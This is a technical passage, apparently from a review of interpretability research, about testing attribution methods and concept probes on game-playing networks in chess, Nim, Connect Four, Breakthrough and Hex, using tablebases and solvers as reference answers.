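Agreement also depends on the positions tested. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's top move. They removed training positions that can arise only through promotion, such as those with three White queens, then tested the network on these and on other unfamiliar boards.

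| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| other positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| starting positions with the back rank shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| many rooks and knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network follows the rules far more reliably than it chooses the same move as Stockfish. The abstract of the conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's strategic reasoning as "more limited".

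Legality is exact, but the right-hand column is weaker evidence because it counts only Stockfish's choice as correct, and many positions have several good moves. Puzzles usually have only one good move, which makes agreement easier. In the bottom row, White has up to 15 knights and probably many ways to win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may not be a mistake. The smallest of these boards have seven pieces, few enough for a tablebase to identify the moves that give away the win.

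On the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network made four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece. It played legally in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pin. The four failures would be a good test for any claim that a network's representation of pins controls whether its moves are legal.

### A perfect strategy that networks struggle to learn

Nobody knows a short formula for perfect chess, so a chess network's mistakes are not surprising. Nim has such a formula when the player who takes the last object wins. It is the exclusive-or rule that Garrido Merchán's hand-written network applies. If $s = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_k$ is the exclusive-or of the pile sizes, the player to move is losing when $s = 0$. Otherwise, at least one pile $x_i$ can be reduced to $x_i \oplus s$, which is a winning move.

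Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Every column contains two ones, so $s = 0$ and the player to move is losing. If that player reduces the 5 to 4, the piles become 011, 100 and 110, and $s = 1$. The only winning reply is to reduce the 3 to 2, which gives every column an even number of ones again.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim through self-play, first with five piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then with piles of 11 and 13 added. The value output classified positions as won or lost with 90 per cent accuracy on five piles, just over 60 per cent on six and about 50 per cent on seven. The policy was much better than random choice on five piles but almost the same as random on seven.

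The policy result is more convincing. Of the 3,840 five-pile positions, 384 are losing, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90 per cent. Most seven-pile positions are wins too, so always predicting a win could score far above the 50 per cent that Zhou and Riis treat as random guessing.

From the five-pile starting position in Nim, the winning move is to take the whole pile of nine, and the policy gives it a probability of 97.9 per cent. If the pile of seven shrinks to five, the only winning move is to take seven from the nine, but the policy gives 97.4 per cent to taking eight, and the search fails to find the right move in four million simulations. A researcher who looked only at the starting position could easily conclude that the network had learned the exclusive-or rule.

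Two control experiments suggest that the rule itself causes much of the difficulty. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables on five piles, the policy's accuracy roughly doubled. When they gave each player separate piles, so that the best strategy was to take one object at a time, the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Leela has related trouble in a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. Its policy gives 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one, although a few simulations correct the choice.

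*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024, revised 2026) offers an explanation from circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of limited size and depth can compute. Each column of the exclusive-or is a parity problem, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot solve this for inputs of every length if its number of layers is fixed and its size grows only polynomially. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so no small group of bits is enough to decide it.

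Riis proves that a restricted class of shallow networks has the same limitation. Their weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range as the input grows, so a small, fixed number of active inputs is always enough to switch on a unit. An OR of small ANDs can therefore replace each unit. Riis connects this to Nim through boards with one pile of two and many piles of zero or one. The only winning move is to take two from the pile of two if the number of ones is even, and one if it is odd, so choosing the right move on all such boards requires computing parity.

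A network can avoid the problem if it has more information or more time. If the previous position had $s = 0$, the network can compare it with the current one and cancel the opponent's change, as in the three-pile example. In supervised training on 20 piles, a network that was given both positions learned to do this, while one that was given only the current position did poorly. Riis also describes methods that combine the results of several simulated games or read the piles one at a time while keeping a running total.

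The theorem alone does not explain the self-play failure. It concerns boards of unlimited size, and on a small board suitable weights can express the rule, as they do in Garrido Merchán's network. Zhou and Riis also used a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, and Riis's proof does not cover such networks when the number of steps grows with the board. Riis states that the theorem concerns what networks can represent, not what training will find.

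Extra information does not always help a network play perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp, in which players take bites from a rectangular grid. The programs played both games strongly but not perfectly, and showing the network earlier positions did not make its Chomp play perfect. Also training on the solver's moves produced perfectly consistent play in full games on a 10 × 11 Chomp board, but not on a 9 × 10 board or in Connect Four.

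## Testing attribution methods on board positions

A tablebase lets researchers calculate how much each piece contributes to the true result of a position without using a neural network. They can then compare these exact scores with the ones an attribution method produces for a network. However, "contributes" has more than one reasonable definition, and different definitions can give different scores even though every tablebase value is exact.

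### Occlusion, gradients and Shapley values

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ pieces on the board apart from the kings, and let $f(S)$ be the value of the position that contains only the kings and the pieces in $S$. The function $f$ can be a network's value output, an engine's evaluation or a tablebase result.

Occlusion removes one piece and measures the change:

$$o_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Gradient methods remove nothing. A chess network's input has a number for each combination of piece and square, normally 1 if the piece is there and 0 if it isn't. A gradient method calculates how fast the network's output $F$ would change if one of these numbers, $x_j$, changed slightly. This slope is $\partial F / \partial x_j$, and researchers often multiply it by $x_j$ so that only pieces on the board receive a score. The slope can be close to zero where the network is already almost certain of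 the result, even if the piece is essential. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, therefore adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, usually all zeros, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Halfway along this path, every piece is half present. A network can process this input, but it doesn't correspond to any chess position, so a tablebase cannot provide the correct output.

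To calculate Shapley values, start with bare kings and add the other pieces one at a time. Record how much the value changes when piece $i$ arrives, then average this change over every possible order of adding the pieces:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before piece $i$. The scores add up to $f(N) - f(\emptyset)$, the difference between the value of $f$ for the full position and its value for the bare kings.

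Calculating exact Shapley values for the $n$ pieces besides the kings requires evaluating $2^n$ positions, which is too many for a crowded board. A seven-piece ending has only five such pieces, so it requires 32 positions, whether the values come from a tablebase or a network. On small endings, a researcher can therefore compute a network's exact Shapley values and use them to check a faster approximation, without knowing who is winning. Separately, the researcher can use the tablebase to check whether the network evaluates those 32 positions correctly.

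### Perfect values, conflicting scores

Removing a piece from a tablebase position usually leaves a legal position that a smaller table covers. Suppose a White win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, and White is to move in an ordinary position where no piece is in danger. White wins with a bishop and a knight against a bare king, but removing either piece lowers the value to 0 because the other cannot force mate alone. If White has two rooks instead, removing one leaves the value at 1 because a single rook is enough to win.

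| Pieces on the board besides the kings | Bishop and knight | Two rooks |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 0 | 1 |
| only the second | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Occlusion score of each piece** | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of each piece** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the bishop and knight ending, whichever piece is added second turns a draw into a win, so each gets the credit in half of the orders. In the two-rook ending, whichever rook is added first gets the credit, so each rook's average is again one half.

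Occlusion measures whether White would still win without a given piece, while Shapley values divide the credit for the win among the pieces. Occlusion scores add up to 2 in one ending and 0 in the other, although each has one win to explain. Shapley values add up to 1 in both, but they do not distinguish a piece that White needs from a spare one. If a researcher used exact Shapley values as the answer key, occlusion would be marked wrong in both endings even if its scores were computed correctly. Knowing the exact value of every position therefore does not determine which definition of importance is right.

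Gradient scores also depend on how the output is defined when a piece is only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how present the two pieces are, from 0 to 1. The formula $ab$ matches the table for the bishop and knight, and $a + b - ab$ matches it for the two rooks. With both pieces fully present, the slope for each piece is 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second, the same as the occlusion scores. Integrated gradients give each piece 1/2 in both endings, as Shapley values do. Infinitely many other formulas match the table at 0 and 1 but differ in between, so two networks could agree on every legal position and still receive different gradient scores.

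A piece's importance also depends on which output is used. White usually needs more moves to mate with one rook than with two, so a score based on distance to mate would give both rooks some importance.

Occlusion and Shapley values can give different answers about whether a piece matters at all. In one example, White has a king on b6 and a rook on b7, Black has a king on a8 and a pawn on h5, and it is Black's move. Black's only legal move is to push the pawn, after which White moves the rook to h7 and mates on h8. Without the pawn, Black would be in stalemate. If a White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, occlusion gives the pawn a score of +1. The Shapley value also includes the pawn's effect when the rook is missing. In that case the pawn promotes and Black wins a game that would otherwise be drawn, so the effect is −1. The pawn's Shapley value is the average of the two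 effects, which is zero, even though White's win depends on the pawn.

Removing some pieces creates an illegal position. The kings have to stay, and any other piece may be blocking a check. Suppose White has a bishop on a1 and a knight on d4, the Black king is on h8, and White is to move. Removing the knight leaves Black in check on White's turn, and no table has an entry for that position. A researcher could give Black the move instead, which here leads to a draw, as expected with a lone bishop. But changing whose turn it is can change the result by itself, as in king and pawn positions where the opposition decides the game.

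*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) defines a piece's value as its occlusion score under Stockfish 17. Tang and colleagues calculated this score for more than 12 million pieces from grandmaster games. About 1 per cent of the values are missing, either because removing the piece gave an illegal position or because Stockfish behaved inconsistently when running on several processor cores. A network they trained on the scores predicts them to within about 0.65 pawns on average. This result shows how predictable occlusion scores are, but not whether they are the right measure of importance. Tang and colleagues attribute their definition to earlier work by Francesco Spinnato, but he used Shapley values.

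### Piece-by-piece scores for Stockfish

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied Shapley values to Stockfish 17.1. Engines report an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, with arbitrarily large numbers for forced mates, which would swamp any average. Spinnato therefore converts the score $s$ into a probability that White wins:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

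An even position scores 0.5, as does a position with only the two kings. Stockfish searches the full position for five seconds and each reduced position for a tenth of a second, so the scores depend on both the network and the search.

One example has a White king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4 against a Black king on c7 and queen on c6, with White to move. Stockfish rates the position as even. Each rook gets +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the three scores sum to zero.

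The position has only five pieces, so a tablebase could check every value behind these scores. With either rook missing, Stockfish gives White about a 28 per cent chance. A queen nearly always beats a rook, so both positions are almost certainly lost for White. If they are and the full position is a draw, exact values of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss would give each rook +1/3 and the queen −2/3. The balance between the pieces is the same, but the size of the scores depends on how Stockfish's evaluations are converted into probabilities.

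Most of the other examples concern whether the scores make sense to a chess player. In one position, a mobile White rook gets +0.56 while a Black rook trapped behind pawns gets only −0.32. In another, a White pawn counts against White because it blocks a mate that would be possible in several of the reduced positions. Spinnato also compares engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gives a White rook more weight than the Black queen (0.41 against 0.30), while Leela gives them 0.35 each. The position has far too many pieces for a tablebase, so there is no exact answer for judging which engine is closer.

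When removing pieces creates an illegal position, Spinnato switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, assigns it a value of 0.5. The kings never get a score, even in a famous game where the best move was a quiet king move. The calculation takes about five minutes on a laptop with about 14 pieces besides the kings, and becomes impractical with more. Spinnato also warns that a piece's score is not the change in evaluation from removing it. In the two-rook ending, for example, each rook gets credit for half of the win, but removing either one doesn't change the evaluation.

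### Pieces that experts and rules pick out

An earlier test used human experts as the standard. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Explain Your Move* that methods based on a change in the overall evaluation highlight the wrong pieces. In their main example, Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it would make every White move worse, so these older methods mark it as important.

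Their method, SARFA, compares a piece's effect on the chosen move with its effect on the others. It converts the engine's scores for the legal moves into probabilities. It then removes the piece and calculates $\Delta p$, the fall in the chosen move's probability, and $D$, a measure of how much the relative probabilities of the remaining moves have shifted (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The piece's score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$:

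$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is high only if removing the piece hurts the chosen move and leaves the ranking of the others largely intact.

Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 chess puzzles, and Puri and colleagues used the majority view as the answer key. The attribution method SARFA achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every relevant piece ranks above every irrelevant one. Removing a random piece that the experts considered irrelevant did not change this score.

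SARFA's maps also helped people solve puzzles. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with one from SARFA. With maps from two older methods, they solved 41 and 25 per cent, which was worse than with no map.

These results are good evidence that SARFA's maps are useful to chess players, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The experts' labels explain why a move is correct, not why the engine chose it. Most of the experiments also used Stockfish 10, which chose its moves by searching with a hand-written evaluation, so they did not test explanations of a neural network. Puri and colleagues also point out that SARFA cannot score empty squares, though an open line is often the reason a move works, and that it removes pieces one at a time. It could therefore overlook both pieces when two do the same job.

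In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) used rules instead of experts. They extracted 30 million positions from online games and divided them into checkmates, checks and positions without check. They then trained a network that classified these positions with 99 per cent accuracy. For each checkmate, a program marked the pieces whose removal would end the mate, including attackers, pieces that guard escape squares and pieces that block the king's escape.

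They then measured how far each method's scores were from these marks on the checkmate positions. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 14.2 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of one layer. Occlusion is easily the best method by correlation distance (first column) but one of the worst by Euclidean distance (second column). Correlation distance compares only the pattern of the scores, while Euclidean distance also compares their size, and occlusion's scores went far beyond the marks' range of 0 to 1. Correlation distance is probably the fairer measure, since an attribution score has no natural unit.

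Occlusion also had an advantage, because the marks come from removing pieces one at a time, as occlusion does. Its near-perfect correlation mainly confirms that the network detects when a removal ends the mate. Like occlusion, the marks miss redundant pieces. If two pieces guard the same escape square and do nothing else, removing either leaves the mate intact, so neither gets a mark.

Mücke and Pfahler call their marks "near ground-truth" because other explanations would be equally valid. For positions without check, they marked every square that the opponent controls. No method's scores correlated more than weakly with those marks. The network may have used a different criterion, in which case a faithful method's scores should differ from the marks.

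### Controlling what the network sees

Removing a piece can also produce a position unlike those the network was trained on. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) point out in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* that adding or removing one piece often changes the whole nature of a chess position, which makes it hard to isolate what that piece contributed. They also doubt maps from Grad-CAM, a related gradient method. The maps highlighted relevant pieces, but it seemed unlikely that none of the others affected the network's output.

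An alternative is to train a second network to select which pieces to include in the chess network's input and mask the rest, with a penalty for including more. The chess network has no direct access to what is masked, so the resulting map reliably records which inputs it received.

This guarantee has limits. Training from scratch would have taken too long, so Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to imitate an existing one through the mask, and the map describes the new network rather than the original. The new network can also predict the positions of pieces the mask hides. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the mask gave little importance to the king that White was about to mate, apparently because it stood where kings usually stand after castling. When Hammersborg and Strümke moved the king to a less common square, its importance rose. They concede that the mask may obscure information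 without removing it. The mask also depends on the whole board, so the choice of which pieces to show could carry information about the hidden ones.

Information can be withheld more cleanly in Connect Four, because a player can find a legal move without knowing who owns which piece. Two players drop pieces into seven columns and try to line up four. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) therefore hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces while their agents learned through self-play. The agents' input still showed which squares were occupied, and boards with missing colours were a normal part of their training.

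An agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden still played well when it had full information. It chose the same move as a perfect solver on 39 of 41 turns, the same number as an agent that had always seen every colour. An agent trained with up to all the colours hidden matched the solver on only 29 turns.

For the first test, Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 positions in which the agent had at least 90 per cent confidence in an immediately winning move. They treated the three pieces already in the winning line of four as the correct answer, then counted how many of them each method ranked in its top three.

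Shapley values, estimated by revealing the pieces' colours in random orders, identified at least two of the three pieces in at least 75 per cent of positions. The estimates used only orders in which at least half of the colours were already visible when the piece's own colour was revealed. Including boards with fewer visible colours made the results worse, even for the agent trained on such boards, because its moves became almost random when most colours were missing. Training a network on the kind of inputs used in the test is therefore not enough if the training provides no sensible output to learn for them.

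The second test was a tournament. Each method scored the pieces by their importance to the move that the agent would make with full information. The agent then chose its actual move after seeing the colours of only the highest-scoring half. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. The idea was that identifying the important pieces should help the agent win.

| Method | Tournament | Finding the three winning-line pieces |
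|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | top group | better than sampled Shapley values |
| Guided backpropagation | top group | better than sampled Shapley values |
| Frank–Wolfe | top group | worse than sampled Shapley values |
| Gradient | middle group | better than sampled Shapley values |
| LRP | middle group | better than sampled Shapley values |

DeepShap, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass scores backwards through the network using special rules instead of the ordinary gradient. The Frank–Wolfe method, named after an optimisation algorithm, searches for a small set of colours that keeps the probability of the agent's chosen move as close as possible to its original value.

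The Frank–Wolfe method was among the best in play but weak at finding the winning line. Wäldchen and colleagues found that it often picked pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. The plain gradient and LRP did well on the winning line but were only average in play.

That finding casts doubt on the standard as well as on the method. The three pieces explain why the move wins, but it is an assumption that they also explain why the network chose it. If the winning move also blocks a line of three opposing pieces, the network might choose it as a block, and a faithful method would then highlight the opponent's pieces and fail the test. To check the assumption, a researcher could hide the colours of the three winning-line pieces, show the rest, and see whether the network still makes the move with confidence.

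The tournament requires no assumption about which pieces matter, but it is biased towards the Frank–Wolfe method. It rewards any selection that preserves good moves, which is almost exactly what that method optimises for. Colours were hidden at random during training, whereas the methods hide them systematically, so some of the resulting boards may have been rare in the training data.

Hiding colours also makes a game's solution less useful, because a board with unknown colours has no single result under perfect play. Even a complete solution of Connect Four has no entry for such a board. Removing a chess piece leaves a position with an exact tablebase result, but the position may be unlike any in the network's training data.

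### Breakthrough and the network as its own judge

The widest comparison uses Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. Pieces move one square forwards, straight or diagonally, and capture diagonally. There are no draws. Pálsson's thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024) includes a study with Yngvi Björnsson that compares seven attribution methods on a 5 × 6 board. They trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 self-play games and applied the methods to its value output.

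The removal test used 10,000 positions from self-play. The agent played each one out against itself, first unchanged and then without the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest. If a method ranks pieces well, removing its top piece should greatly reduce the number of games won by the player to move, and removing its bottom piece should reduce it little or not at all. The table gives the percentage of games that this player won. On a scale from −1 to 1, the network's average evaluation was zero for the even positions and 0.90 for the favourable ones.

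| Method | Even positions, top piece removed | Even positions, bottom piece removed | Favourable positions, top piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51 | 51 | 90 |
| Occlusion | 31 | 46 | 50 |
| LIME | 34 | 55 | 51 |
| DeepLIFT | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| GradientShap | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 38 | 58 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 | 56 |
| Gradient × input | 49 | 52 | 66 |

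LIME removes random sets of pieces and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. GradientShap is a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines.

Gradient × input is clearly the weakest method at finding important pieces, since removing its top choice in an even position hardly matters. Differences of one or two percentage points between the other methods may be noise, because each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the nine groups of positions were about equal in size.

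Removing the piece with the lowest Shapley value raised the win rate from 51 to 58 per cent. This is plausible in Breakthrough, where players must move and sometimes have only harmful moves left. Pálsson suggests that losing an unimportant piece may help a player avoid such positions.

The smallest-sufficient-set test started from positions where the player to move had a slight advantage. Pálsson and Björnsson removed that player's pieces one by one, starting with the one the method ranked lowest, and tracked the win rate. A good ranking should keep the win rate up for as long as possible, because the most important pieces are removed last. LIME and sampled Shapley values did best, while occlusion and gradient × input did worst.

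The winning-piece test measured how highly each method scored, four half-moves before the win, the piece that would reach the far side and win the game. LIME and sampled Shapley values again did best, giving this piece high scores, and occlusion did worst.

Occlusion did very well when one piece was removed and badly when many were, and the two-rook ending suggests why. Occlusion gives both rooks a score of zero, which passes a single-removal test because removing either rook does no harm. A test that keeps removing the lowest-ranked pieces could remove both rooks early and lose the win. LIME and Shapley values consider combinations of missing pieces, as the longer test does. Each test therefore favours methods that resemble it, so the overall ranking depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

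The agent's self-play was also the only measure of how much removing a piece mattered. If the agent misjudges a type of position, it may play badly both with and without the piece, making a piece that is vital under perfect play look unimportant. This is partly reasonable if the question is which pieces affect this agent's play. But the methods explained a single output of the network, whereas the outcome of a game depends on many later moves. When few pieces remain, an exact solver could probably replace self-play, which would let researchers separate errors in the agent's play from errors in the attributions.

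The winning-piece test should also be compared with a simple baseline that ranks pieces by row, without using the network. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a second model to predict the attribution scores from features of the position. For all three methods they examined this way, the best predictor was the row a piece stood on. A piece that will win within four half-moves is usually far advanced already, so the baseline might pass the test too.

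## Testing probes for chess and game concepts

A probe can pass a test for reasons that have little to do with how the network plays. Passed pawns, for example, are easy to detect from the board, and the activations still contain most of the information about the board, so the probe may be identifying the passed pawns itself. Even if the network computes which pawns are passed, this may not affect its moves.

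### How to train and score a probe

A probe takes the activations $z$ at one layer as its input. For a yes-or-no concept, the probes that McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero calculate

$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $g(z)$ is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The chess network itself stays fixed. Each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily fit accidents in its training data. A penalty on large weights reduces this risk by pushing most of them to zero.

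McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on new positions. For concepts that are either present or absent, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and reported $s = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the probe's accuracy, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For concepts with a range of values, they reported $r^2$, the share of the variation in those values that the probe predicts.

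The probes predicted Stockfish 8's total evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its evaluation function does not need to account for them. In these positions, the probe was probably a better guide to who was winning than the Stockfish score it was trained to predict.

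Scores for some concepts, including threats and material imbalance, peaked in an early layer and then fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Probes detected strategic concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the later layers drift towards "alien representations", which seems too strong. The early layers are closest to the raw board, so high accuracy there may only mean that the concepts are easy to read from the board. The later fall could be the re-encoding that McGrath and colleagues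 describe.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, in which the back-rank pieces start on shuffled squares. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent when they trained the probe on ordinary positions and tested it on Chess960. They attribute such falls to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. But the probe, like the network, was trained on ordinary positions, so the patterns could just as well be in the probe.

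### Accuracy without use

McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the raw input, and also trained some probes to predict a random number attached to each position. The random numbers are a weak control because no probe can predict them on new positions. They reveal overfitting, but not how much a probe can learn by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a better control for language models. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

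| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe does almost as well at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but not that the network uses it.

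Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode a property that does not help with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe for tense still reached 78 to 83 per cent accuracy on these networks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes on networks trained on the same number of mixed-tense examples also reached no more than 83 per cent.

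Much of this information came from word representations that the team had taken from earlier training. When the representations were random at the start, probes for tense reached only 60 to 63 per cent. Similarly, a chess network has the positions of the pieces in its input, whether or not it learns to use them.

### Withholding a concept from Stockfish

Researchers can measure how much a concept matters in chess by having two networks play each other. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a regular network for Stockfish 15.1 and six restricted ones. For each restricted network, they removed every training position that showed one chosen concept, which was always less than 14 per cent of the data. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, with both using search. They measured the concept's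 importance by the restricted network's loss in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength.

| Concept withheld | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
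| five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the last concept, expecting it to be irrelevant. The restricted networks' evaluations also changed in sensible ways. For example, without the queen positions, the network valued a queen at about half a pawn less.

They then trained probes on a million positions from online games, using the activations after the network's second layer. For each type of probe, they calculated three numbers per concept: its accuracy on the regular network, the drop in accuracy on the restricted network, and its advantage over a probe on an untrained network. The table shows how strongly each number correlates with the Elo loss across the six concepts.

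| Probe | Accuracy on regular network | Fall after withholding | Advantage over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Probe accuracy on the regular network is only a moderate guide to a concept's importance. The probes detected a bishop pair and a knight pair about equally well, although withholding bishop-pair positions from training lowered the Elo rating by twice as many points. This may be because counting bishops is no harder than counting knights. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the restricted networks as on the regular one, even though the restricted networks had trained on no positions with the concept. Ravichander and colleagues found the same effect with tense.

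The fall in accuracy after withholding looks much more useful for predicting Elo loss. When Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five concepts, the average error was 8.8 points using the neural network probe's accuracy on the regular network, and 3.7 points using the fall in accuracy.

However, six concepts is a very small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.20 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.73, and 0.43 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.92. The ranking of the methods could easily change with another six concepts.

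Withholding data also creates a different network, a problem that testing more concepts would not solve. The fall in accuracy and the Elo loss both compare this restricted network with the regular one, so anything that makes the restricted network worse in general could increase both. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that discarding positions may also remove other valuable concepts that tend to occur with the chosen one. Their experiment measures what a network gains from training on certain positions, but it does not show how a bishop pair affects the regular network's evaluation of a position.

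### When linear probes miss information

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but simple probes can miss information that a network contains. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input had 768 numbers, one for each combination of piece type, colour and square. The middle layer had 32, and the remaining layers used them to rebuild the board with 99.7 per cent accuracy.

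The rebuilt board is computed only from those 32 numbers, so any information a probe can read from the board must also be present in the middle layer. Pálsson and Björnsson tracked two concepts during training: whether White has a queen, and whether a White queen stands on its starting square. The accuracy of probes on the rebuilt board kept rising or stayed at 100 per cent. In the middle layer, the linear probe's accuracy levelled off and then declined, as if the network were losing the information. A neural network probe followed the true trend much more closely.

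The set-up is artificial, as Pálsson and Björnsson say, but Stockfish's network is small and may compress information heavily too. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent. A more powerful probe can find concepts that the linear one misses, but a control task is needed to measure how much of its accuracy comes from memorising.

### Hex positions built around a concept

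*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared probe results with the behaviour of an AlphaZero-style Hex program, without retraining it. The study used a 9 × 9 board and nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the pieces by filling the other.

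To train the probes, the researchers generated boards that contained a pattern and similar boards in which the pattern's pieces were scattered. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, ran the scrambled boards through the network and trained new probes on the resulting activations. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex.

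Each concept also had 100 test boards. In the bridge test, White intrudes on a bridge that is part of Black's chain across the board. Black wins if it completes the bridge and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect pieces, and the probes detected most of these concepts with good selectivity. The exceptions were two patterns called ladders, which the probes detected easily but with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders lie along the edge of the board and have few possible arrangements.

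The program's behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds the right moves before the network learns the concept by imitating the search. If so, a program can pass a behavioural test before its network encodes the concept, and a fair comparison with a probe must test the policy without search.

The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. It still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. But a wasted move is not necessarily a mistake, since a player who is already winning may still win after making one. An exact solver could identify which wasted moves throw away a win.

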